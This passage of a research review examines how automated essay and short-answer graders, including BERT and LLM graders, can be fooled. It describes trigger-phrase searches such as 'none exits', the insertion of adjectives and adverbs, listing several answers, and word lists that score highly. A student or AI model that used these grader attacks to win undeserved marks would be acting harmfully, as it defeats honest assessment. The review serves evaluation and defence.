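Adversarial training gave the best balance between rejecting generated answers and agreeing with human raters on real ones. The researchers added 1,000 generated answers to the training data, and shuffled answers worked best, improving rejection on average across all the test sets. This transfer is encouraging because random characters and shuffled words have little in common. Of the countermeasures compared on the feature-based engine, adversarial training reduced agreement with human raters on real answers the least, although the engine remained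 vulnerable to some attacks.

Filters that screen answers before grading were less successful. One filter rejected answers with too many words missing from a dictionary, but it also rejected about 3.6% of real answers, which would be about 190 of the 5,224 in the test data. A teacher could check that many by hand, but the rejected answers would probably come disproportionately from poor spellers. The filter is also poorly suited to 14 of the 25 sets, because they consist of real words.

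The other filter estimated each answer's probability from the frequencies of single words in the training answers and rejected any answer with zero probability. It caught more of the generated answers but also rejected over half of the real ones. One word that never occurred in training makes an answer's probability zero, so a single unusual spelling could exclude a good answer.

### Trigger phrases

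Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, adapted the universal trigger search of Wallace and colleagues to find short phrases that a student could put in front of an ordinary wrong answer to fool the grading model. This is less risky for the student than submitting random characters, because a teacher who looked at the answer would be less likely to notice.

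One attack targeted a BERT grader that compares a student's answer with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. One question asks how to tell which of two minerals is harder, and the reference answer says that the harder one will scratch the other. The grader rejected the answer "that it stay the scratch" but accepted it with "none exits" added to the front.

The original search looks for words that increase the grader's error. That isn't quite what a cheat wants, because relabelling an incorrect answer as contradictory is also an error but earns nothing. Filighera and colleagues therefore tried a measure that rewards only the wanted label:

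$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(f_t(x_i))}{\sum_{l \in L}\exp(f_l(x_i))}$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ answers with the trigger in front, $f_l$ is the grader's raw output for label $l$, $L$ is the set of three labels and $t$ is the label "correct". The fraction is the probability that the grader assigns to "correct", so the sum grows as more answers get closer to being graded "correct". Searches using this measure found slightly better triggers than searches using the original, but the researchers ran each search only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

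On new answers to familiar questions, the trigger "none would" reduced the grader's accuracy on incorrect answers from 84.7% to 41.8%. Only about 9 of those 43 percentage points came from additional answers being labelled correct. Most of the rest came from answers newly labelled contradictory, so the fall in accuracy greatly overstates what a student would gain by using the trigger.

The researchers searched for triggers using 1,227 incorrect answers about electricity, although the grader was trained on other science questions. They then tested the best 20 on the grader's usual test answers. They also tried triggers on another of the ten copies of the grader they had trained. The table gives the share of incorrect answers that each copy accepted with the most successful trigger. The last two columns, calculated from those shares, show how many questions a student must answer correctly to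 expect half marks if the grader accepts every correct answer.

| Grader and test answers | Accepted without trigger | Accepted with trigger | Correct answers needed without trigger | Correct answers needed with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked copy, familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% | 43% | 36% |
| Attacked copy, new questions | 27.4% | 37.5% | 31% | 20% |
| Attacked copy, new subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% | 36% | 21% |
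| Other copy, familiar questions | 17.7% | 32.5% | 39% | 26% |
| Other copy, new questions | 27.2% | 50.0% | 31% | 0% |
| Other copy, new subjects | 29.0% | 46.1% | 30% | 7% |

Filighera and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a student could pass an exam with a 50% threshold without answering anything correctly. That is true on average for the fifth row, but the grader was marking questions for which it had no scored answers in training, and it accepted more than a quarter of the wrong answers even without a trigger. On new questions, the attacked copy's ordinary errors alone lowered the knowledge needed to pass from 50% to 31%, and the trigger lowered it further to 20%.

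Many of the wrong answers that the triggers made acceptable showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic, as the mineral answer does, so a student with nothing relevant to write would probably gain less. The figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because the researchers chose the best triggers by their results on the same test answers.

Longer triggers worked worse, unlike those for essays. On familiar questions, the best two-word trigger got 53 incorrect answers accepted, the best three-word trigger 42, and the best four-word trigger 9, well below the 31 the grader accepted with no trigger.

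Because triggers also worked on the other copy, keeping a grader secret may not protect it. Some triggers did better there than on the copy used to find them. But the two copies had the same design and training data. An attacker who had to imitate an unknown commercial grader would know much less about it, and the experiment doesn't measure how well triggers would work in that case. The transfer from electricity questions to other sciences is more impressive, because the two collections have different authors and subjects.

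### What students find without a search

The trigger search requires access to the grader's internal calculations. In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) studied how well students could fool a grader without that access. The 24 members of a university course on educational technologies had a week to submit answers to a BERT grader through a web page. For each answer, they saw only the label the grader returned, and they gave the label they thought was right.

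One question asked why the root grows first when a seed germinates. The reference answer is that the root takes up water for the plant. The grader accepted "plant water", "The plant needs no water" and "Because Chewbacca eats plant water", but rejected "Because the seed needs liquid", which is nearly correct. Six of the 14 students who commented on the grader noticed that it relied on keywords, and three noticed that it overlooked negation or reversed meanings.

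The grader accepted 44 (13.4%) of the 328 answers that the students considered incorrect. Filighera and colleagues regard this rate as a lower bound because students typically stopped sending wrong answers once they had found a reliable trick. Still, it is hardly higher than the 12.4% of ordinary wrong answers to familiar questions that the attacked copy in the trigger study accepted. The students' examples are therefore better evidence than their success rate. They show that a few attempts can uncover a rule, such as "mention the plant and water", that a student could then use deliberately.

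The grader also rejected 132 of the 262 answers that the students considered correct. More students complained about this than about any trick. A wary student might conclude that the grader's mistakes were as likely to lower their mark as to raise it.

One student put "None exists" in front of a wrong answer and got it accepted. The phrase nearly matches the published trigger "none exits", so the student may have known of the earlier work. Another submission tried to run code on the server, and the researchers excluded it from the analysis. Commands inside answers became a much more serious problem with later attacks on language model graders.

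### Adjectives and adverbs

A phrase such as "none exits" looks odd to anyone who checks the answer. In a later attack, which Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues cite, Filighera and a partly different team avoided this by inserting adjectives and adverbs at natural places in incorrect answers. For example, "the mineral is heavier" might become "the mineral is actually heavier". The answer is still wrong, so the model should still grade it as incorrect.

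The attack needed no access to the grader's internal calculations. It reduced the accuracy of graders built on BERT and on T5, another pre-trained transformer, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Essay scorers showed the same oversensitivity.

The team also showed the altered answers to people, who found them less natural than the originals, but the edits didn't significantly increase graders' suspicions of cheating. Awkward wording is common in real student answers, so it makes a poor warning sign. Graders might still notice the edits, particularly if the same adverb appeared in every answer on a paper, but the result is a reason to doubt that occasional human checks would catch this kind of cheating.

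### Listing several answers

A student who can't choose between two answers can write both. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report that Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues (2025) tested this strategy on a matching grader for medical questions, along with five strategies that use only the question's text. The questions describe a patient and ask, for instance, for the most likely diagnosis.

| What the simulated student submits | Success rate |
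|---|---|
| Words picked at random from the question | 6–16% for these five strategies |
| Consecutive words from the question | |
| Medical terms picked at random from the question | |
| Keywords that an expert picked from the question | |
| A summary of the question by the language model GPT-3.5 | |
| Several answers, one of them correct | 57% |

Even the low rates are a problem, since repeating the description of a patient is no answer at all. But listing was far more successful, and the reason lies in how a matching grader works. It represents each answer as a vector and usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that a list's vector is roughly the average of the vectors of its $k$ answers, and that any two of those answers have a similarity of $c$. The similarity between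 the list and each answer in it is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}$$

A list of two unrelated answers ($c = 0$) has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them. Plausible wrong diagnoses are usually related to the right one, and with $c = 0.6$ the similarity is 0.89 for a list of two and 0.82 for a list of five. Adding wrong answers therefore lowers the list's similarity to the correct answer only slowly, and more plausible ones lower it less.

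In this simple model, the list is as close to each wrong answer as to the correct one, so the label depends on which answers the grader has stored. These probably include many wordings of the correct diagnosis, since many students give it, but perhaps no example of a particular wrong one. In that case, the nearest stored answer is a correct one, and the grader copies its label without checking whether the student has also written something false. A stored list that people had marked incorrect would be an even closer match, so training on such lists is an obvious remedy, and Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues went on to test it.

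The 57% success rate applies only when the list contains the correct answer, so a student must already have narrowed down the possibilities. A student torn between two equally likely diagnoses, one of them correct, would succeed half the time by choosing at random and 57% of the time by listing both, a gain of only seven points. With three candidates, a random choice would succeed a third of the time, so listing all three would help much more if its success rate stayed near 57%.

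### What the student must know

The acceptance rates from these studies aren't directly comparable because Ding and colleagues count partial credit as acceptance, the medical grader gives only "correct" or "incorrect", and the graders and questions differ. It is more useful to compare the attacks by what a student would need to carry them out.

| Attack | What the student needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
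| Random characters | Nothing | Over 90% accepted on each grader's worst question |
| Text from the medical question | The question in front of them | 6–16% accepted |
| Trigger phrase | Two memorised words and a wrong answer, preferably near the topic | Acceptance up by 9 to 23 percentage points |
| Adjectives and adverbs | A wrong answer and words that work on the grader | Accuracy down by 10 to 22 percentage points |
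| List of answers | A shortlist that includes the correct answer | 57% accepted |
| Shuffled correct answer | All the words of a correct answer | Up to 60% accepted |

The shuffled answers in the last row are an unlikely way to cheat, because a student who knows all the words of a correct answer would do better to write them in order. Shuffling is useful for testing whether a grader relies on word order, but the high acceptance rate of shuffled answers is little help in estimating how many undeserved marks students could gain.

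When the grader accepts a list of answers, it gives full credit for partial knowledge. This is a failure under the medical exam's rules, though a limited one, because the student knows something. An exam could reduce the problem without changing the grader by telling students to give one answer and limiting its length to a few words.

Accepting a random string is much worse, even if no student would ever submit one. It means the grader can award marks to text with no content, and the same fragments may be earning marks unnoticed in ordinary wrong answers. A length limit wouldn't help, as "nswvtnvakgxpm" has only 13 letters.

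## Large language models as graders under the same tests

Trained scorers often miss shuffled sentences and false statements because their training essays did not train them to detect either. An LLM grader works from written instructions instead and can generate reasons for its score.

An LLM grader's scores depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4's average essay grade was 5.60 with basic instructions and 5.03 with the grading criteria added. Strict instructions don't guarantee strict grading. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that GPT-4.1, under a harsher version of its instructions, gave Estonian exam essays an average of 18.2 points out of 27, while human graders averaged 13.95. Testers therefore need to use identical instructions for the original and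 damaged versions of an answer.

LLM scores also vary between runs, which can help identify doubtful grades. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* had Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) grade each short science answer ten times, and left the answer for people to grade if too few runs agreed. Requiring more agreement raised accuracy on correct/incorrect labels from 77.4% to 81.1%, but reduced the share of answers graded by machine from 98.2% to 85.6%.

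### Shuffled sentences

Wang and colleagues gave the same altered TOEFL essays to trained scorers and to LLM graders prompted without example essays. The test set had 1,100 essays, and the table shows the average change in score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Grader | Sentences shuffled across the essay | Words swapped | Misspellings added | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (trained) | −0.06 | −1.24 | −0.92 | +0.99 |
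| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.76 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.29 | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.92 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.37 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | −0.19 | −0.41 | −0.56 | +0.64 |

All four LLM graders penalised shuffling more than DeBERTa did, and GPT-3.5 deducted seven times as much. They also raised the scores of corrected essays, so they weren't marking down every altered text.

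The penalties are still small. In the toolkit's survey, people deducted an average of 24% for shuffled sentences, equivalent to about 0.7 points on an essay scored 3. The LLM graders deducted 0.2 to 0.4 points. The survey may exaggerate what an exam rater would deduct, but even half that deduction would exceed the penalty from GPT-4 or either Llama model.

The LLM graders agreed with human raters much less closely than the trained scorers did. On ordinary TOEFL essays, GPT-3.5 had a QWK of 0.41 and GPT-4 had 0.38, compared with 0.74 for DeBERTa. Wang and colleagues report that training GPT-3.5 on a few hundred scored essays brought its agreement close to BERT's, and that the model remained sensitive to organisation.

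When Ravindran and Choi scrambled all the words in each essay, the scores from their trained DeBERTa model fell by an average of 2.10 points on a 1-to-6 scale. Essays that people had rated 6 lost 4.29 points. Reordering the blocks of text between line breaks lowered scores by 0.06, close to the result for DeBERTa in the table.

They also added ten words found mostly in low-scoring essays, many of them misspelled, such as "presendent". Scores fell by 0.13 points, only slightly more than when they added ten words typical of high-scoring essays, so this scorer seems to penalise stray words of either kind.

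### Lists of adjectives and adverbs

Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of graders under attack in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, a paper for a 2024 Brazilian conference. The attackers were hypothetical students who could submit texts and see the scores but knew nothing about the grader. The researchers fitted a linear formula to scored essays using 72 text measurements and found that adjectives and adverbs had some of the largest weights. Assuming that students would eventually discover this by trial and error, they wrote ten texts that exploit it.

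The essays follow the format of Brazil's national entrance exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The researchers used BERT and Phi-3 models trained on scored essays but only asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to apply the exam's criteria, so Gemini is the only LLM grader in the comparison. The table shows total scores out of 1,000 for seven of the texts.

| Text | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
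|---|---|---|---|
| List of adverbs | 360 | 80 | 560 |
| List of adjectives | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| Both lists | 400 | 160 | 520 |
| Both lists, repeated in four paragraphs | 480 | 400 | 280 |
| Sentence full of adjectives, 40 copies | 640 | 240 | 0 |
| Sentence full of adjectives and adverbs, 40 copies | 680 | 240 | 40 |
| Stock conclusion, copied in seven paragraphs | 800 | 560 | 160 |

The list of adjectives begins "Good, bad, big, small" and has only twelve words in its English version. Gemini gave it 640 points, including 160 out of 200 on the criterion for the essay's conclusion, although the list has no conclusion. Gemini gave the lists 120 points on most criteria, so it may default to a middling mark when there is little to assess.

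Gemini handled repetition much better than BERT. When Silveira and colleagues submitted only the first paragraph of the stock conclusion, Gemini gave it 440, compared with 160 for the full text of seven copies. BERT's scores rose as texts became longer and more repetitive.

The paper concludes that all the models are vulnerable to simple attacks. It sets the threshold for a successful attack at a score of 600, because Brazilian schools usually require six or seven out of ten to pass. By that standard, four of the ten texts succeeded against BERT, one against Gemini and none against Phi-3. A score of 560 for a copied conclusion falls below the threshold but is still clearly too high.

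Ten invented texts can reveal a weakness but not how common it is. The paper also gives only one score for each text, and Sunkavalli's results for Brazilian essays suggest that two runs of an LLM grader can easily differ by 60 points on this scale. Chance could therefore explain the order of Gemini's scores for the three short lists, but not the difference between 640 for a word list and 0 for a repeated sentence.

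### Empty, garbled and mismatched answers

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* replaced real answers with fixed text such as "solution" or "I don't know". Qwen rejected over 90% of these replacements. In some of the remaining cases, it gave credit for the single word "solution" because it filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer, which its instructions included for comparison.

Real but irrelevant answers may be harder to reject than empty ones. Qwen frequently labelled answers "partially correct" when human graders had labelled them irrelevant.

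*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a contest in which models graded answers from 0 to 100 against a source text. Other language models had written most of the answers. When the organisers shuffled the words of an answer or substituted an unrelated source text, the average rating fell from 83 to 33 for Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and from 66 to 13 for GPT-4.1 nano, but only from 62 to 55 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's ratings were so widely spread that nearly all must have been close to 0 or 100, so it gave more than half of the damaged items close to full marks.

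In two further tests, the organisers garbled or replaced the question, or substituted an answer to a different question. Gemma's ratings still averaged 59 and 67. Some high ratings were justified, because "the text does not say" is a good reply to a question the text can't answer. But others were not, such as the 95 points Gemma gave to an explanation of how bacteria produce insulin, when answers had to come from a source text about a political party's election committee.

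Walsh and Ivan tested a scorer built on GPT-5 models by randomly altering characters in 545 answers to a test that doesn't assess spelling. With 30% of characters altered, "robust to spelling errors" became "rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs", yet the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 5. It fell to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. The scorer should ignore spelling mistakes on this test, but a person who couldn't read an answer would have no basis for giving it a 3. Walsh and Ivan did not ask people to rescore the altered answers, so the point at which the scores should have dropped is unknown.

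The scorer also gave higher scores to off-topic answers when they were written for a question about the same skill. These answers averaged 2.38 and only 13% got the minimum score, while answers to questions about a different skill averaged 1.69. A sensible answer about resolving one conflict can therefore earn credit on a question about a different conflict.

### Planted errors

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a better-controlled design. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write answers to general questions and then plant errors in them, such as a wrong date or a reversed fact. Graduate students checked that each change deserved a penalty. The resulting set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless variants for comparison. The answers aren't student work, but the planted errors resemble some that students make.

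The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's score changed when it graded one answer at a time.

| What the grader had to do | Writing errors | Factual errors | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 27% | 33% | 17% |
| Explain and give a score | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| Explain and give a score, using a rubric | 15% | 27% | 4% |

The paper concludes that rubrics may not help a grader detect subtle errors, since scores changed less often with one, but the results for harmless edits suggest a different reading. Without a rubric, the grader that gave explanations changed its score for 46% of factual errors but also for 29% of harmless edits, so many of the changes were probably noise. With a rubric, those rates fell to 27% and 4%. The grader missed more errors, but a changed score was much better evidence of an error. The rubric's coarse 1-to-3 scale may partly explain why scores changed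 less often, although widening it to 5 points improved detection only slightly.

Giving the models a reference answer helped more. With the unaltered answer as a reference, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 11% of the answers with factual errors and 63% of those with harmless changes. Llama 3 gave full marks to 1% of the answers with factual errors, but to only 13% of the harmless variants, so its low rate on the answers with errors mostly reflected strict grading overall. This remedy is limited to short factual questions because essay questions rarely have a single reference answer.

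*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, argues that a small difference in wording or punctuation can change the correct score for an answer, and that a language model may miss the difference.

Studies of longer texts found similar failures. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, weakening the soundness of research papers left the models' average soundness rating unchanged to two decimal places. *HoWToBench* (2026) dropped or repeated up to three paragraphs or sentences in 50 texts written by language models. An LLM evaluator that planned its own assessment did not reliably give the altered texts lower scores, but the paper's own method, Tree of Writing, did, so the grading procedure can matter as well as the model.

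### Comments and scores

An LLM grader can mention a flaw in its comments without lowering the score, or lower the score without explaining why. To look for the first problem, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo search the graders' explanations whenever a damaged answer had kept its original score. Some explanations mentioned the error, but most did not, so reading them would help a teacher find only a few more mistakes.

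Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo comment on 200 pairs of original and altered essays by learners of English, with about 25 pairs for each kind of edit. Three annotators then tried to detect the edit from the comments alone. They succeeded for 80% of the essays with swapped words, but for only 40% of those with sentences shuffled within paragraphs and 20% of those with sentences shuffled across the whole essay. With so few essays, the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance.

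Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 often criticised the organisation of the original essays as well, because learners' essays tend to be imperfectly organised. A comment such as "improve the flow of ideas" is therefore weak evidence that the grader has detected a shuffle. A better test would be whether the comment identifies a specific misplaced sentence.

### Penalties and rewards for style

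LLM graders can also be oversensitive to style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal wording lowered a Llama model's essay scores by 1.90 points on a ten-point scale and a Qwen model's by 1.20. Grammar errors lowered them by only 0.60 and 0.30 points, respectively. Both models also penalised non-native phrasing. Some of these deductions may be justified in a writing exam, but not in an exam that assesses only content.

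In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote TOEFL essays with more advanced vocabulary and sentence structure. The larger Llama 3 model scored the rewritten essays 1.19 points higher out of 5, while the trained scorers raised their scores by 0.24 to 0.42. Vocabulary counts on a language exam, so higher scores may be fair, but one rewritten essay changed opening a store to "inaugurate my own boutique", which a human rater might find pompous.

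Vocabulary had much less effect on Walsh and Ivan's scorer, probably because the scorer checks for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and relies less on an overall impression of the writing.

### Which models these tests cover

The newest models in these experiments, from the GPT-5 family, appear only in Walsh and Ivan's hybrid scorer. Walsh and Ivan fitted its scoring formula to human ratings from a collection of 26,571 answers, so its good results may not apply to a GPT-5 model that reads a rubric and grades an essay directly.

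The shuffled-essay tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, and the word-list tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash. All of these are now old models. Claude 3 Opus is the only Claude model that any of these studies tested on damaged answers, and Doddapaneni and colleagues used it in just one setting because of its cost. Sunkavalli's essay study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but it measured how consistent their scores were, not how the scores changed when essays were damaged. It is not yet known how current Claude and Gemini models would grade a shuffled essay or a list of adjectives.

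## How automated scorers rate essays written by language models

An essay written by a language model tests a scorer's robustness even if nobody has deliberately altered it, because it differs from the student essays in the scorer's training data. A scorer can learn to treat correct language as a sign of sound reasoning, but a language model can write nearly flawless sentences even when its argument is weak.

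Researchers compare the machine's score for an essay written by a language model with the score that human raters give the same essay. They need the human score because there is no undamaged original to compare with. A high machine score alone does not show that the scorer is wrong, because the essay may be good.

### GRE essays scored by e-rater

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with e-rater, ETS's feature-based engine, in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*. They had each of ten language models from 2023 and 2024 write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions, for 2,000 essays in all. They asked for about 500 words, the typical length of a GRE essay, so length probably explains little of the result. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that language models had written them.

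| Model | Human mean | e-rater mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 1 | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

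The e-rater mean was higher for every model. Leaving out Llama 1, the gap averages 0.61 points.

Human raters gave 78% of Llama 1's essays a 2 or less, which the GRE scale describes as "seriously flawed" or worse, but e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more, which means at least "adequate". Vicuna and Koala are versions of Llama 1 with further training. Human raters scored their essays about two points higher than Llama 1's, but e-rater scored them only about half a point higher.

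E-rater also distinguished less between good essays. Human raters split GPT-4's essays almost evenly between 4 and 5, while e-rater gave 98% of them a 5.

Zhong and colleagues had 200 student essays from 2021 on the same two questions but don't report the human and e-rater means for them, so the study lacks a useful control. If e-rater also scored good student essays a few tenths of a point too high, that part of the gap would have nothing to do with language models, but it could hardly explain a gap of 2.22 points. The ten models are now old, and the gap may be different for current ones.

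### Where the extra points may come from

In *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS, Hao (2026) attributes the gap to how e-rater learned from student essays. E-rater gives weight to language features because they usually accompany good reasoning in student work. When a language model's essay does very well on those features but is not equally well reasoned, the same weights inflate its score.

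Zhong and colleagues' e-rater measurements only partly support this. The table compares students' essays with those by GPT-4o and Llama 1. For the four error measures, values closer to zero mean fewer errors. Segment counts and lengths are converted from logarithms.

| Measurement | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics (punctuation, capitals) | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.036 |
| Usage (articles, verb forms) | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.041 |
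| Grammar | −0.082 | −0.075 | −0.081 |
| Style (such as repeated words) | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.344 |
| Segments of the essay | 8.3 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Words per segment | 73 | 44 | 84 |
| Letters per word | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

Both models did clearly better than students on mechanics and usage, but only slightly better or no better on grammar and style. GPT-4o also used longer words and divided its essays into more segments, which may have raised its scores. Those two features can't explain the large gap for Llama 1, whose essays had shorter words and fewer segments than the students' essays.

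The study doesn't report how much each measurement contributed to the scores, so it's unclear which ones caused the gap. But none of the seven assesses whether an argument makes sense, so a tidy text with poor reasoning would lose few points, as the meaningless BABEL essays did.

Hao maintains that the findings don't suggest e-rater is flawed, only that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That defence is reasonable for essays that people also consider good, but less convincing for Llama 1's essays, most of which failed by the exam's own criteria. A student who wrote tidy but badly reasoned prose without AI might benefit from the same weakness.

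Human raters also reward polish. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three university students of Korean language and literature scored six school essays and 24 essays by four language models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100, and the school essays averaged 53.4. Spelling and suitable register accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. The models' essays received the maximum spelling score in all 72 ratings.

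The models also scored 2.1 points higher for sufficient evidence. Students scored 3.1 points higher for creativity of content and 1.2 points higher for natural phrasing. The sample is tiny, and the readers guessed at each essay's source while scoring it, which may have influenced their marks. Half of the points were for expression, so a rubric that gave more weight to ideas might have produced a different gap.

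### Neural scorers and familiar text

An earlier study, *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023), found that whether model-written essays scored higher or lower than student essays depended on the type of scorer. The researchers trained seven scorers on student essays from ASAP and an English exam for language learners. They then scored 1,537 essays that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same questions, and later added 1,486 by GPT-4.

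On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT gave GPT-3.5's essays an average of 0.78 and human essays 0.68. RoBERTa also scored GPT-3.5's essays higher. A feature-based scorer gave GPT-3.5's essays lower scores than human essays, about 0.65 compared with 0.72. A recurrent network and a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, scored human essays 26% to 32% higher than GPT-3.5's.

These comparisons come from a statistical model that adjusts for essay length, which had by far the strongest effect on the scores. Scorers in use do not adjust for length. On ASAP questions, their unadjusted marks for GPT-3.5's essays were typically higher than the marks people had given student essays. A student who submitted a long essay by GPT-3.5 might therefore have received a higher mark even from some of the older scorers.

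Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa favour GPT text because it is familiar, since all these models learned from some of the same material, including Wikipedia and large collections of books. In support, they found that the two scorers gave more internal attention to certain words that appeared only in GPT's essays. But they also consider that BERT and RoBERTa, which agreed best with human raters on student essays, may simply have been better at recognising good writing. The study has no human scores for the GPT essays, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

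### Do LLM graders prefer their own essays?

A grader shows self-preference if it rates its own text above equally good text by others. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) had language models answer the same exam questions and grade their own and each other's essays. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with each grader's score for its own essays in bold.

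| Grader | Essays by GPT-4 | By GPT-4o | By Llama 3 | By Qwen 2.5 | By DeepSeek-R1 | By people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | **0.702** | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.674 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o | 0.638 | **0.696** | 0.708 | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.472 |
| Llama 3 | 0.670 | 0.675 | **0.702** | 0.484 | 0.626 | 0.520 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.657 | 0.674 | 0.700 | **0.724** | 0.676 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.605 | 0.608 | **0.597** | 0.507 |

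The graders scored model-written essays above human ones in 24 of the 25 comparisons, the exception being Llama 3's low average for Qwen's essays. The evidence that graders favor their own essays is much weaker. Only Llama 3 and Qwen rated their own essays highest, and DeepSeek-R1 rated its own lowest among the models.

A grader's high score for its own essays may reflect general leniency, or essays that every grader likes. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents statistical methods for checking automated graders, separates these influences with a model of this form:

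$$\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{grader}_i) + \beta_2(\text{author}_i) + \beta_3(\text{grader}_i, \text{author}_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the predicted level of rating $i$, $\beta_0$ the overall level, $\beta_1$ the grader's leniency and $\beta_2$ the author's standing with all graders. Self-preference would appear in the last term, $\beta_3$, which is the amount a particular grader adds for a particular author.

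A rough calculation from the five models' averages puts $\beta_3$ for a grader's own essays at +0.07 for Qwen, +0.04 for Llama 3, and between −0.01 and +0.01 for the other three. Part of the effect for Qwen and Llama 3 comes from that single low average. There is no consistent preference for the same company's models either. GPT-4 rated GPT-4o's essays highest, but GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's fourth out of five.

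This method can't detect a preference that all the graders share, because $\beta_3$ can be zero even if every language model overrates text by language models. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback written by people and machines, cites research in which the bias persisted when a different model did the evaluating. It suggests that graders may favour familiar kinds of text rather than their own text specifically. In that case, choosing a grader from another company wouldn't solve the problem.

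Style may also contribute. The two models tested in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* deducted points for informal and non-native wording, which is common in student essays and probably rare in essays by language models.

The most extreme scores come from the Estonian exam study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. GPT-4.1 gave 19 of its own 20 essays the full 27 points (nine marks from 0 to 3) and took one point off the other, for an average of 26.95. It also graded student essays more generously than people did, so the near-perfect scores could reflect self-preference, general leniency, good essays, or all three.

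To isolate self-preference, researchers would need essays that human raters scored equally, some written by the grading model and some by other authors. Oketch and colleagues had no human scores for the model-written essays, so the preference for them may be partly or wholly due to their quality.

Studies of other tasks control for quality better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Some unjustified preference remained, particularly when the grader had answered the question badly. Having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

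In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), language models graded olympiad mathematics proofs that people had also scored. Compared with the human scores, Claude 3.7 favoured OpenAI models' solutions by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, clearly favoured them. The graders therefore did not consistently favour solutions from their own company's models, though these results may not apply to essays.

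### The text and the student

An accurate score for a text can still mismeasure the student who submits it. Suppose a student whose own GRE essay would earn a 3 submits one by GPT-4o. Going by the averages above, human raters would give it 4.67 and e-rater would give it 5.32. Only 0.65 of the student's 2.32-point gain comes from e-rater's error. Even a perfect scorer would award the other 1.67 points, because the submitted essay is better than the student's own.

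Some questions also ask for personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. ASAP question 8, for example, asks for a true story involving laughter. ChatGPT often added a disclaimer when a question asked for personal opinions or experiences, and Bevilacqua and colleagues removed these disclaimers before scoring. BERT and RoBERTa scored GPT's narratives about 15 points out of 100 higher than human ones. The writing may have deserved the higher scores, but a student who submitted an invented story would not be describing their own experience.

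The separation is harder when a model only revises a student's draft. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, scores rose after GPT-4 Turbo rewrote learners' essays in more advanced language. Even if the revised text deserved the higher score, the added vocabulary isn't the student's, so the score is a misleading measure of the student's English.

### Retraining and other responses

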